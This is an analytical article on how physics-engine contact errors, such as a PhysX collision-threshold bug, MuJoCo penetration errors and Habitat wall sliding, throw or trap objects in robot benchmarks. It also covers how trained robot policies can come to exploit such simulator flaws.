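MuJoCo pushes overlapping shapes apart like a spring with a damper. For an overlap *r* that changes at speed *v*, the solver aims for an acceleration of −*bv* − *kr*, where *b* is the damping and *k* is the stiffness. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, which describes a simulator with the same rule, explains that the overlap shrinks to zero over roughly a set time constant and does not overshoot. An ideal spring of this kind with time constant *T* accelerates an object from rest to a top speed of *d* / (2.718 × *T*), where *d* is the initial overlap. MuJoCo's default *T* is 20 ms, so an overlap of 21.5 mm produces a top speed of about 0.4 m/s.

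The difference is large for an object that leaves straight upwards:

| Rule | Speed from a 21.5 mm overlap | Height reached |
|---|---|---|
| Whole overlap in one 4 ms step | 5.4 m/s | 1.5 m |
| One fifth of the overlap per step (β = 0.2) | 1.1 m/s | 6 cm |
| Spring with a 20 ms time constant | 0.4 m/s | 8 mm |

These figures are for one contact. A real object may overlap several convex pieces at once, and its speed can then be quite different.

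### How a can flew out of a basket

The can described in the first section flew out of a basket in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots that runs on the SAPIEN simulator, which uses PhysX. The policy, LingBot-VA, had just let go of the can, which was drifting at 0.2 m/s. One physics step later, the can was moving at 22 m/s, with no part of the robot touching it. This jump in speed happened between two video frames, so a video shows the can in flight but not what launched it. Zhou and colleagues could examine the jump because their auditing tool, SimuGuard, records every object and contact at every physics step.

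At that step, PhysX reported that a piece of the can had sunk 27.5 mm into a piece of the basket wall, although the two pieces had been 21 mm apart when the step began. At 0.2 m/s the can moves only 0.8 mm in 4 ms, so it could not have reached the wall.

Zhou and colleagues found 99 such contact artifacts on this task, with a median reported overlap of 21.5 mm. In the 35 episodes they traced in detail, the two pieces were actually a median of 15 mm apart. The can's velocity changed by 4.36 m/s, fairly close to the 5.4 m/s calculated above.

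To find out which part of the engine caused the false contact, they restarted episodes from one step before the artifact, making one change at a time. The contact disappeared when they either cleared the engine's stored contact data or reduced the contact offset, the distance at which PhysX starts to generate contacts between shapes that are close but not touching. Both changes affect collision detection, so the solver was apparently responding correctly to a contact that did not exist. They then ran PhysX's collision code outside the simulator on the recorded positions, and it returned the same false contact.

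### Why PhysX reported an overlap

The fault was in GJK, which searches the set of differences between two shapes for the point nearest the origin. It uses a point, line segment, triangle or tetrahedron whose corners belong to that set. In each round it finds the point of this figure nearest the origin, drops the corners it no longer needs, and adds a new corner closer to the origin.

A triangle is a problem if its corners lie almost on one line, because rounding errors then make it hard to tell which way the triangle faces. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, therefore discards such a triangle and continues with a line segment. It applies this test:

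|**ab** × **ac**|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷

Here **ab** and **ac** are two sides of the triangle, measured in metres. The length of their cross product is twice the triangle's area, so the test depends on area and rejects small, well-shaped triangles as well as very thin ones. For a right triangle with two legs of 1.8 cm, the left side is (0.018 × 0.018)², or 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the limit. With legs of 1.9 cm it is 1.30 × 10⁻⁷, and the triangle passes.

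The number 2⁻²³ is the relative precision of the engine's 32-bit numbers. It would be a sensible limit for a ratio, but the code compares it with a length to the fourth power, so the outcome depends on the unit of length. With the same scene in centimetres, the left side would be 100 million times larger and the triangle would pass easily.

Thin-walled containers are vulnerable to false contacts because their convex pieces are small. The piece of basket wall in the recorded episode measured 12 by 20 by 15 mm. RoboTwin's basket has 54 pieces and its can has 22, so 1,188 pairs might come close enough for a check. With this version of PhysX, a finer decomposition can therefore make a false contact more likely.

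After discarding a good triangle, GJK stops making progress and exits early. It returns two points that are not the closest ones and skips a check that would have ruled out the contact. In the recorded episode, it returned a distance of 26.95 mm for pieces that were 21.1 mm apart. That distance is too large but still correctly indicates a gap. The false overlap appears only in the next stage.

PhysX next looks for the face of each piece that contains the supposed closest point. One of the points is now inside its piece or on the piece's far side, so PhysX picks a face that points away from the other object. The other object is behind that face, so PhysX treats the whole distance from the face to the object as overlap. The false depth equals the gap plus the thickness of the piece. For example, if a can is 15 mm from a piece that is 6.5 mm thick, PhysX reports an overlap of 21.5 mm. PhysX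 sets no upper limit on the depth it accepts, and the solver removes all of it in one step.

### Evidence for the cause

PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, so a right triangle now fails only if its legs are shorter than about 0.35 mm. Zhou and colleagues used this change to test their explanation. They collected 20 false contacts, four from the can task and 16 from a task where the robot stacks three bowls. They also collected four real contacts between overlapping bowls. The code from version 5.3.1 reproduced all 24. When they replaced only the part containing the threshold with its 5.4.0 version, all 20 false contacts disappeared and the four real ones kept their depths of 11.7 to 18.0 mm.

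Version 5.4.0 contains another correction to the same routine. Adding only that correction removed none of the four false contacts from the can task, so it did not cause the improvement.

They then changed the threshold in a copy of SAPIEN's library and ran the scripted demonstrations that come with RoboTwin. These demonstrations use the exact positions of the objects and no learned policy, so policy errors could not affect the results. Over 60 runs per task, the number with a contact artifact fell from 18 to 1 for the can and from 6 to 0 for the bowls. The new threshold also changes some ordinary contacts while the robot grasps the can, so the runs do not match step by step, but small differences in the grasp can't easily explain a combined drop from 24 to 1. Updating SAPIEN to 3.0.3 does not fix the problem, because that release still contained the old version of PhysX.

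Stored data made the fault harder to find, because two runs with the can in exactly the same position could have different outcomes. To save time, PhysX starts each GJK search from the figure it found in an earlier step, and the false contact in the recorded episode appeared only when the search started from a figure stored five steps earlier. Switching off this storage system, called the persistent contact manifold, from the start reduced the number of artifacts in the can episodes from 152 to 3. *PhysX Best Practices*, a guide for users of the O3DE game engine, also suggests switching it off when an object that intersects the terrain "might rocket into space". This doesn't prove that both problems have the same cause, because PhysX uses a different contact routine when the manifold is off, and O3DE's advice is about objects that really do overlap.

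Real overlaps can throw objects just as violently. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 difficult contact scenes in MuJoCo, PhysX and Rigid IPC, a research simulator that guarantees no two objects intersect at the end of a step. In one scene, a heavy cube lands on a light one. In PhysX the cubes overlapped by 32 mm, and the light cube shot out at 63 m/s. Nothing moved faster than about 3 m/s in the other two simulators. The lower GJK threshold did not change PhysX's result because the overlap was real. Lowering the threshold removes one source of deep overlaps but does not change how PhysX responds to them.

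### The same overlap in different engines

To compare those responses, Zhou and colleagues put RoboTwin's can in its basket without a robot. They started the can from 300 positions near the one in the recorded episode, each with a random orientation, and 288 of these starts had a real overlap of at least 5 mm. They ran each simulation for half a second, using the same convex pieces, masses and 4 ms time step in PhysX and MuJoCo. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm away.

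| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX with RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation speed at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
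| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

MuJoCo's advantage comes largely from its time constant setting. With a shorter time constant, it threw 42% of the cans, although not very far. In PhysX, only a limit on the separation speed reduced the share of throws. A later section covers this limit as a fix.

Users often add solver iterations, which are repeated passes over the contact list, to make a simulation more accurate. Here the extra iterations nearly doubled the exit speed. PhysX has both position and velocity iterations, and the test raised both, from 10 to 32 for position and from 1 to 8 for velocity. The position iterations seem to be responsible, because in a separate test, in which the can started 20 mm deep in the basket floor, using 32 of them raised its speed from 4.20 to 11.92 m/s. NVIDIA's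 guide recommends a limit on the separation speed but adds that more velocity iterations may help, and this addition may still be right.

This separate test also included Bullet:

| Engine and setting | Speed from 10 mm | Speed from 20 mm |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX with RoboTwin's settings | 0.04 m/s | 4.20 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 0.24 m/s | 1.05 m/s |
| Bullet, default | 0.26 m/s | 1.02 m/s |
| Bullet, β raised to 0.8 | 2.63 m/s | 10.22 m/s |

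Bullet adds a 1 mm margin around each shape, so its overlaps were really 2 mm deeper, but this is too little to explain the differences.

Dividing depth by step length does not predict the exact speed well. For PhysX, it gives 2.5 m/s for a 10 mm overlap, but the can barely moved. For Bullet with β at 0.8, it gives 4.4 m/s for the deeper overlap, less than half the measured speed. Across the 300 positions, the median exit speed in PhysX also jumped, from 0.13 m/s for overlaps below 10 mm to 9.4 m/s for deeper ones. In PhysX with these settings, an overlap of a few millimetres, as in the stuck drawer, is therefore more likely to jam an object than throw it.

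The test does not show how often deep overlaps occur in practice, because nearly all the cans started deeply overlapped. The can did not overlap the basket in its recorded position just before the throw, and when it started from there, it left at only 0.23 m/s.

### False contacts in other benchmarks

Some false contacts have a cause other than the GJK threshold. RoboDojo, another robot benchmark, runs PhysX on a GPU, which uses separate code to generate contacts. Zhou and colleagues examined an episode of a RoboDojo task in which the robot puts tubes into a rack. One tube was about 7 mm from a rack wall 2 to 5 mm thick, but PhysX measured from the far side of the wall and reported an overlap of more than 10 mm, and the tube flew out at 4.31 m/s. The researchers reran two similar events on a CPU, starting one simulation step earlier. The overlap did not appear in either, and in the one they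 describe, the tube stayed below 0.6 m/s instead of leaving at 2.6 m/s. This places the fault in the GPU code, but they have not traced it further.

Similar contacts occur in RoboLab, an NVIDIA benchmark with 120 tasks. An overlap between two objects cannot grow by more than the distance they move, yet in 60 of 832 suspicious events, the reported growth exceeded that distance by more than 2 mm. In one case, a bottle of salad dressing moved 0.1 mm while its overlap with a robot finger jumped to 30 mm. Most of the other 772 events had overlaps of less than 3 mm, and many of those were probably ordinary contacts.

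MuJoCo also makes such errors. In one episode of LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, the robot was putting a mug into a microwave. MuJoCo calculated a penetration depth of 242.8 mm between the mug and a plate of the microwave, while its own distance function gave 1.4 mm. Removing 242.8 mm of overlap within one of LIBERO's 2 ms steps would have required a speed of about 121 m/s. Soft contact greatly reduced the effect, but the error still pushed the mug out of the gripper at 1.57 m/s, and the episode failed.

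### Objects that start inside the floor

Some benchmark files already contain overlaps. Zhou and colleagues found objects partly inside the floor or the table in 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting scenes. These are the 500 scenes of LIBERO-Object, a set of ten tasks, and 150 scenes from three tasks in another set, LIBERO-10. A task's scenes differ only in the objects' horizontal positions, so a wrong height in one is repeated in all of them.

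The deepest object was a bottle of salad dressing, 37.7 mm inside the floor. MuJoCo pushed it out at 1.38 m/s within 10 ms, and it hopped and landed again. Objects embedded in the table were at most 14.6 mm deep but left at up to 1.83 m/s, so depth alone does not determine the speed in MuJoCo either.

The effect on the score was small because LIBERO waits 0.75 seconds before the policy takes over, which gives the objects time to come to rest. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy succeeded in 96.2% of the 130 episodes that began with such an overlap and in 94.8% of the other 270. The two groups contain different tasks, so the difference does not mean that the overlaps helped. An engine that removed the whole overlap in one step would have launched the salad dressing at nearly 19 m/s, and a short wait would not have returned it to its original position.

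### Objects that stick to an open gripper

An overlap can also hold an object to the robot's hand. In RoboLab, one finger of a fully open gripper lifted a plate 10 cm, and a drill hung from a finger past the edge of the table. Zhou and colleagues first noticed the problem when a remote control stuck to a gripper in an episode their detector had not flagged.

A separate rule is meant to catch objects that stick to the gripper after it opens. It flags an episode if, half a second after the gripper opens, the object touches only the fingers and then moves at least 10 cm with them within two seconds. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes (3.7%). Of 20 flagged clips reviewed, 10 showed the object sticking to the gripper or passing through it. The other 10 looked normal, and in five of those the robot was packing cans or boxes into a bin.

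They have not found the cause. Catto's table suggests one possibility. If a finger ends up inside an object made of several convex pieces, the contacts on either side may push it in opposite directions and hold it in place, with friction carrying the object's weight. An open gripper could then lift a plate with a single finger. This would not explain objects that pass through the gripper, which must have had too little contact force rather than too much.

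Only 5 of the 179 flagged episodes counted as successes, so excluding them all raises the scores. The success rate of π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 for one type of robot, rises from 28.1% to 29.2%, and that of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 rises from 8.8% to 9.1%. Half of the clips reviewed were normal, so the true effect is probably about half as large.

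## How a learning agent comes to rely on a collision error

The policy did nothing to cause the false contact that threw the can out of its basket. But when an error recurs in the same place, a policy can learn to use it. The learning algorithm compares only scores, so it treats a high score the same whether it came from skill or from a fault in the simulator.

### Why training favours overestimated strategies

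For a policy π, let *S*(π) be the average return (total reward) in the simulator and *R*(π) the average return on a real robot. The simulator's overestimate of the policy is

*e*(π) = *S*(π) − *R*(π)

Training looks for the policy with the highest *S*, here called *p*. Let *q* be the policy that would do best on the real robot. Since *S*(*p*) is at least as large as *S*(*q*), it follows that

*e*(*p*) − *e*(*q*) ≥ *R*(*q*) − *R*(*p*) ≥ 0

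The simulator therefore overestimates *p* at least as much as *q*. The middle term is the real performance the robot loses by training in the simulator, and it can be as large as the difference between the two overestimates.

Suppose the reward is one point for an open drawer, so the average return equals the success rate. Hooking the handle works 90% of the time both in the simulator and in reality. Dragging the drawer open by a dent works 98% of the time in the simulator and 10% in reality. Training favors dragging by the dent, which raises the success rate by 8 percentage points in the simulator but lowers it by 80 on the real robot.

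The same thing can happen when the simulator scores the chosen policy correctly. If a hull fills the handle, hooking never works in the simulator, so the best option there is a pinch grip that succeeds 60% of the time both in simulation and on the real robot. The robot still loses 30 percentage points of success because the simulator underestimated hooking.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for simulators with randomly drawn settings, such as mass or friction. They call it the simulation optimization bias:

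bias = E[max *Sₙ*(π)] − max E[*S*(π)] ≥ 0

Here *Sₙ*(π) is a policy's average return over *n* randomly drawn simulators, E is the average over all possible draws, and each maximum is over all policies. For example, suppose a latch opens to the left in half of all homes and to the right in the other half, and the policy must choose a direction without seeing the latch. No policy can average better than 50% across all homes. But after training on one simulated latch, the best policy scores 100% on that latch, so the bias is 50 points. With two randomly drawn latches, the best score averages 75%, so the bias falls to 25 points.

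This proof assumes that the real world is one more draw from the same distribution. That assumption fails if every simulated copy of a drawer has a dent that the real drawer lacks. Training on more copies then does not reduce the overestimate.

### How an agent finds the error

Training can reinforce a trick only after the policy has produced it by chance, which is more likely with more attempts. ManiSkill's policies trained for two million steps each, or at least 10,000 attempts, since each attempt lasts at most 200 steps. If an untrained policy catches a fingertip in a usable dent once in 100,000 attempts, the chance of it happening at least once in 10,000 attempts is about 10%. In 380 million attempts, it would happen about 3,800 times.

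*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of OpenAI agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, among movable boxes and ramps. At each step after a preparation phase, the seekers gained a point if they could see any hider and lost one if they could not, and the hiders received the opposite. Neither team earned anything for using the objects. The hiders learned to build shelters after about 25 million episodes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and 10 million later the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.

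After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then rode the box to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The flaw was in the rules for movement rather than in collision handling, although people often cite box surfing as an example of agents exploiting physics.

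Other tricks in the same project did involve contact. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI writes in its post on the project that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. Neither the post nor the paper gives a count of these cases, and there was no real-world version of the game to compare with.

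A staged reward can lead a learning agent to a collision error much sooner. ManiSkill's reward draws the gripper towards the handle, so the robot will explore a dent beside the handle far more often than one in a bottom corner. If the robot then drags the drawer open by the dent, it gets the same score as if it had used the handle.

The error also has to recur under conditions that the policy can bring about. ManiSkill's dents met this requirement because each policy trained on a single object whose shape never changed. The false contact in RoboTwin depended partly on data that PhysX had stored several steps earlier. A policy cannot observe that data, so it would have difficulty learning to trigger the contact reliably.

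### A worked example of a dent

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a drawer has a smooth wooden block for a handle. A gripper squeezes the block from both sides with 20 newtons per finger and pulls. If the coefficient of friction μ is 0.3, each finger can pull with at most 0.3 × 20 = 6 newtons before it slips, so the two together can pull with at most 12 newtons.

Another way to state this limit is that the force between finger and block can lean away from the perpendicular by at most arctan μ, which is 16.7 degrees here. Now suppose the collision shape has a dent on each side, and each fingertip rests on a slope that faces partly towards the cabinet. If the slope is tilted by an angle *t*, its perpendicular leans by *t* as well, and the two angles add up:

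greatest pull / grip force = tan(arctan μ + *t*)

| Tilt of the slope | Pull / grip force | Pull with two fingers at 20 newtons each |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (flat) | 0.30 | 12 newtons |
| 10° | 0.50 | 20 newtons |
| 20° | 0.75 | 30 newtons |
| 30° | 1.06 | 42 newtons |
| 45° | 1.86 | 74 newtons |

If the drawer takes 35 newtons to open, the robot succeeds with the 30-degree dents but slips off the real block. The dents have the same effect as raising the coefficient of friction from 0.3 to 1.06. At a tilt of about 73 degrees, friction no longer limits how hard the finger can pull, because the finger is hooked behind the slope.

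The dent can be small. At 30 degrees, a slope 2 mm deep is only about 3.5 mm long measured along the surface, so it would hardly change the average surface deviation that Xu and colleagues use to compare collision shapes. But a broad, flat fingertip would not fit into such a narrow dent, so the robot would have to use the edge or corner of a finger.

Mu and colleagues remark that agents can take advantage of dents, but they do not report how many objects had dents, how many policies used them or how much the success rate rose as a result. They repaired the faulty shapes by hand, which was sensible for a benchmark but leaves the size of the problem unknown.

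### Exploiting an error or compensating for it

A policy exploits an error if it succeeds because of the error and would fail more often without it. A policy may also adapt to an error by compensating for it. Suppose a drawer rubs against its cabinet because their collision shapes overlap, and the policy learns to pull with 60 newtons when 10 should be enough. The policy will probably still open the drawer if someone corrects the shapes, though perhaps with a jerk. The overlap made the task harder, so it did not inflate the policy's score.

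A policy can also benefit from an error without learning anything about it, as when a can is thrown and lands in the basket by chance. Telling these cases apart takes two comparisons. Running the policy with and without the error shows whether its success depends on the error. Doing the same with another policy that never trained with the error shows how much of the benefit requires no learning about the error.

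### Filled handles, high friction and overlapping parts

Xu and colleagues argue that filled handles push policies towards pinching. To show why this matters, they used a two-fingered gripper to open simulated IKEA drawers in three ways: with a scripted pull that relied on friction, with GraspGen, a model that predicts where to grip an object, and with a person steering the robot. They also varied the drawers' resistance, making damping and friction four to five times as high in the high setting as in the smooth one.

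With smooth drawers, all three methods succeeded at least 69% of the time. The differences appeared as resistance rose:

| Handle and resistance | GraspGen | Scripted pull | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knob, normal | 3% | 10% | 79% |
| Knob, high | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Finger-pull handle, normal | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Finger-pull handle, high | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Two-point handle, normal | 32% | 21% | 100% |
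| Two-point handle, high | 11% | 0% | 100% |

A two-point handle is attached at both ends, so a finger can go through the loop. People did this and opened every such drawer, even at high resistance, but only about a third of the others. This fits the explanation that the loop gives a hold that does not depend on friction. In the smooth setting, however, GraspGen and the scripted pull opened 96% and 100% of the drawers with two-point handles. A benchmark with light drawers would therefore not show much of the performance lost by filling in the loop.

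These tests all used the accurate collision shapes, so they compare ways of opening a drawer, not the effect of a bad shape. Xu and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning. They report that policies trained on simplified shapes settled on pulling by friction, while those trained on accurate shapes learned to put a finger through the loop. They call this "definitive proof", but they support it with pictures and give no success rates or number of training runs. The result is still plausible, because the simplified shape fills in the loop and leaves no hole for a finger.

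Pinching a filled handle exploits the collision error when the fingers squeeze the filled part, because the real robot's gripper would close on air there. The same grip may work in reality if the fingers hold the part where the real handle has a bar.

Friction that is too high can also encourage pinching. Dong, He and colleagues (2025) trained a five-fingered hand to grasp objects. In *Closing the Reality Gap*, they write that policies trained to pick objects up from a table frequently exploit unrealistic friction, for example by holding an object precariously between two fingers, and that such grasps fail on a real hand. They therefore turned the simulated hand palm up and dropped objects into it, which they say leads to grasps that enclose the object with several fingers. The final policies worked on the real hand, but the paper does not compare them with policies trained at a table, so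 it is unclear how common the pinches were or how much the new setup helped.

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) warn in *IndustReal* that an agent can exploit inaccurate collisions, because the simulator lets parts sink into each other. Their robot inserts pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. A simulated peg that sinks 1 mm into the rim, for example, might enter a hole that a real peg would miss.

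For each training episode, they sampled 1,000 points on and inside the peg and recorded the deepest overlap with the socket. They then compared four ways of training. The first ignored the overlap, the second discarded episodes with more than 1 mm of it, the third reduced the return as the overlap grew, and the fourth combined the second and third. They tested each method in 5,000 simulated trials and calculated success rates both for all trials and for those with less than 0.5 mm of overlap. The combined method's success rates were 84.9% to 87.6%, while none of the other three got above 40% on either measure.

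Discouraging overlaps helped a great deal, but this does not show that the ordinary policy was exploiting them. If it had found a reliable way to force pegs through the rim, its success rate over all trials should have been high. Overlapping episodes may instead have given misleading rewards that kept the policy from learning any good method. Tang and colleagues do not count how many of the policy's successes depended on an overlap.

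None of these four manipulation papers includes a controlled test of a dent, which would mean training one group of policies on a dented drawer and another on a smooth copy, then running both groups on both drawers.

### Robots that slide along walls

Navigation research has better evidence, which comes from a setting in Habitat, a simulator in which robots find their way through scanned buildings. By default, Habitat lets a robot that hits a wall slide along it. This makes the simulator pleasant for a person to steer, but many real robots stop when they bump into something. Sliding is a deliberate simplification of the collision response and is unrelated to the shape of the wall. Because it is always available, a policy can learn to depend on it.

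Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured the collision error's effect on a real robot. They arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned each layout, and loaded the scans into Habitat. They then tested nine trained models between the same points in the real and simulated rooms, for 810 runs in total. The half on the real robot took about 40 hours.

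Each model received two scores, its success rate and its SPL (success weighted by path length). SPL is zero for a failed run, and for a successful run it is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, with a maximum of 1. Habitat measured each move as a straight line from its start to its end. If the robot slid around a corner during a move, that line cut through the wall, and the robot got credit for a path that no real robot could take.

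With sliding on, the sim-to-real correlation for success rate was low, at 0.18, where 1 would mean that scores in simulation and reality rise together in a straight line. Eight of the nine models succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the real robot varied widely. Kadian and colleagues then tried different simulator settings without retraining the models. With sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL. Of the 36 pairs of models, the number that the simulator ranked in the wrong order by SPL fell from 9 to 5.

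These correlations are uncertain because they come from only nine models. A standard 95% interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18 and from about 0.41 to 0.97 for the one of 0.844. Kadian and colleagues also chose the best of 22 combinations of sliding and motion noise using the same real runs, so the improved figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and the same bias affects policy training.

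Kadian and colleagues attribute much of the low correlation to agents "cheating" by sliding, and write that such policies fail disastrously in the real world. Their individual results suggest a milder effect. Six of the models had trained without sliding and three with it, and their average SPL in the test room was as follows:

| Models | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off | Real robot |
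|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without sliding (6) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Trained with sliding (3) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Models that had never trained with sliding still gained 0.13 when the simulator allowed it, compared with 0.20 for models that had trained with it. Much of the inflation therefore did not depend on learning to exploit sliding, which helps any robot that bumps into a wall. On average, the models trained with sliding did slightly better on the real robot in this room. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the six models trained without sliding had trained with random errors in their movements and the other three had not.

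Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) tested the same setting more directly, though only in simulation, in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* Their agent receives a photograph taken somewhere in a building and has to stop within a metre of that spot. They trained agents with and without sliding for 500 million steps each. One was a small network that learned from scratch. Another, DEBiT, used a vision network that had already learned to work out where two images were taken relative to each other.

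| Training and test | Small network | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Trained with sliding, tested without | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Trained with sliding, then retrained and tested without | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Trained and tested without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |

Both agents lost about 30 points when they could no longer slide. The small network mostly ran out of time, often stuck against an obstacle far from the goal. Monaci and colleagues think this is because it had learned to slide along obstacles. To that extent it was exploiting the error. It still did much better than the same network trained without sliding, at 54.6% against 31.7%.

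Their explanation is that an agent without sliding gets stuck so often early in training that it seldom reaches the last few metres, so it gets little practice comparing the camera image with the photograph. As evidence, they kept only the vision network from the agent trained with sliding and continued training it without sliding, while training the rest from scratch. The result was 38.5%, a modest improvement over 31.7%. DEBiT, which already had good vision, gained nothing from the easier training. It did 22 points worse in the realistic test when trained with sliding than when trained without it.

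An unrealistic collision rule can therefore help an agent learn a real skill and also make it dependent on the rule. A drop in success after the rule is corrected doesn't show that everything the agent learned exploited the error. Some of the new failures may also reflect a lack of practice, because an agent that could always slide along walls never had to learn how to free itself from one.

### A parallel in learned simulators

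The same selection effect occurs in simulators that have no collision shapes. A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts a robot's next state from its recent states and commands, and a policy can train on these predictions alone. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines one for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh trained policies in the published simulator and in three rebuilt versions, then tested them in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot.

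The three policies trained in the rebuilt versions earned higher returns during training (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79) than the policy trained in the published simulator (2.07). In MuJoCo, all three fell in every episode, while the policy from the published simulator fell in 10% of episodes. In a later test, however, two policies from the published simulator fell in an average of 37% of episodes.

Singh traced the failures partly to the training data, 200 seconds of simulated walking without a fall. At most 0.2% of the episodes the rebuilt simulators generated ended in a fall. The policies moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the robot's original policy, and there the simulators' errors favoured them. Singh calls this "model exploitation in a concrete form". The test used only a few policies and a hand-built physics model, with no real robot. Unlike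 Mu and colleagues' work on dents, it measured both the return in training and the outcome elsewhere.

More accurate predictions did not solve the problem. Singh later trained a simulator on 6 million steps from the MuJoCo model, including noisy and random motion. With longer training, it predicted MuJoCo's motion 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead better than the published simulator did. But when Singh ran the robot's original policy in it, the robot fell in 39% of imagined episodes, although it walks reliably in MuJoCo with the same policy. The published simulator produced no such falls.

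## Testing an object by whether a policy can be learned on it

Benchmark builders also test simulated objects by checking whether a learned policy or a planned trajectory can complete the task on them. If so, the object passes, and if not, someone looks for a fault. The test needs no measurements of a real object, and it covers everything that affects the task at once, including shape, mass, friction and joint limits. But a faulty object can still pass, because a policy can succeed by using an error or working around it.

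### ManiSkill's procedure

Mu and colleagues prepared ManiSkill's 162 objects in these steps:

1. Draw every object and discard those with annotation errors. Some doors, for example, had their hinges on the same side as their handles.
2. Look for bad collision shapes and decompose those objects again by hand in Blender, a 3D modelling program.
3. Put each object in the simulator and search for a way to complete the task.
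4. If the search fails, fix the object and search again, until every object passes.

Inspection and policy learning catch different faults. A door with its hinges on the wrong side moves normally in the simulator, so a robot could learn to open it and only a person would notice the mistake. The stuck drawers passed inspection, and the team discovered them when it tried to learn a policy. An overlap of a millimetre or two between a drawer and its cabinet is hard to see but can hold the drawer shut.

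Besides repairing collision shapes, Mu and colleagues adjusted sizes and physical parameters such as friction to make the tasks solvable. Lowering friction can let a drawer pass even if it still rubs against its cabinet. The procedure also stops at the first repair that lets the robot succeed. If a new decomposition removes an overlap but adds a dent that gives the gripper a better hold, the drawer passes and nobody has a reason to check it again.

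The team also steered the gripper with a mouse and keyboard and tried to solve the tasks themselves, which they say exposes most physical artifacts and most reasons why a task can't be solved. Because a trained agent could still find an exploit that a person would not try, they watched videos of trained agents and corrected the environment when the behaviour looked unreasonable. They do not report how many videos they watched or what they found. If the videos showed the visual mesh, as the simulator's cameras do, a small dent in the collision shape would have been invisible, and a viewer would have had to notice that a fingertip was dragging a drawer by its smooth front.

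### How the cross-entropy method searches

For step 3, Mu and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, the sampling search described in the first section. It keeps a mean and a standard deviation for each of the about 2,600 numbers in the robot's sequence of commands (13 joints over 200 steps). After each batch, it recalculates both from the *K* sequences that had the highest reward.

If *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ are the values of one command in those *K* sequences, the update is

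new mean *m* = (1/*K*) Σ *aᵢ*,  new standard deviation = √((1/*K*) Σ (*aᵢ* − *m*)²)

ManiSkill combines this with model-predictive control, which usually means planning a few steps ahead, carrying out the first command and planning again from the new state. The search needs no camera images or training, but it needs a reward that rises as the robot gets closer to its goal.

Even with a good reward, the search can fail on a sound object. Suppose the handle is 200 mm to one side of the gripper, and the reward rises as the gripper approaches it. The search starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 40 mm, and each round keeps the best tenth of a large batch. The mean moves to 70 mm in the first round, then to 99 and 111 mm, while the standard deviation drops to 16, 7 and 3 mm. Because each round cuts the standard deviation by more than half, the search stops at about 119 mm, 81 mm short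 of the handle. With an initial standard deviation of 80 mm, the same search reaches the handle. Many versions of the method add noise to prevent this, and repeated planning also helps, but a failed search is still weak evidence that the drawer is stuck.

Mu and colleagues also used these searches to check the reward function, since a search takes minutes rather than the hours needed for reinforcement learning. When a search failed, the fault could therefore be in the drawer or in the reward, and someone had to find out which.

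### One trajectory or a trained policy

A successful search proves that at least one sequence of commands completes the task from one starting state. That sequence might depend on a fingertip landing within a millimetre of a particular seam, and might fail if the robot started slightly further to the left. A trained policy is better evidence because it has to work from many starting states.

A successful trajectory can be fragile. In *ManiSkill2*, the successor to ManiSkill, Gu, Xiang and colleagues (2023) converted the commands from 100 successful demonstrations of each of four tasks for use with a different controller, aiming to reproduce the same motion. In three tasks, 98% to 100% of the converted demonstrations still succeeded. In the fourth, where the robot turns on a faucet, 80% did. The robot pushes the faucet's handle instead of gripping it, so contact is irregular, and small deviations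 can add up until the push misses.

ManiSkill has stronger evidence for some of its objects. The benchmark supplies 300 successful demonstrations for each training object, and the robot's position varies between demonstrations. At 15 minutes per starting position, finding them with the cross-entropy method could have taken 75 hours per object. Mu and colleagues instead trained a separate policy for each object with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Training and recording took about two days on four machines with eight graphics processors each.

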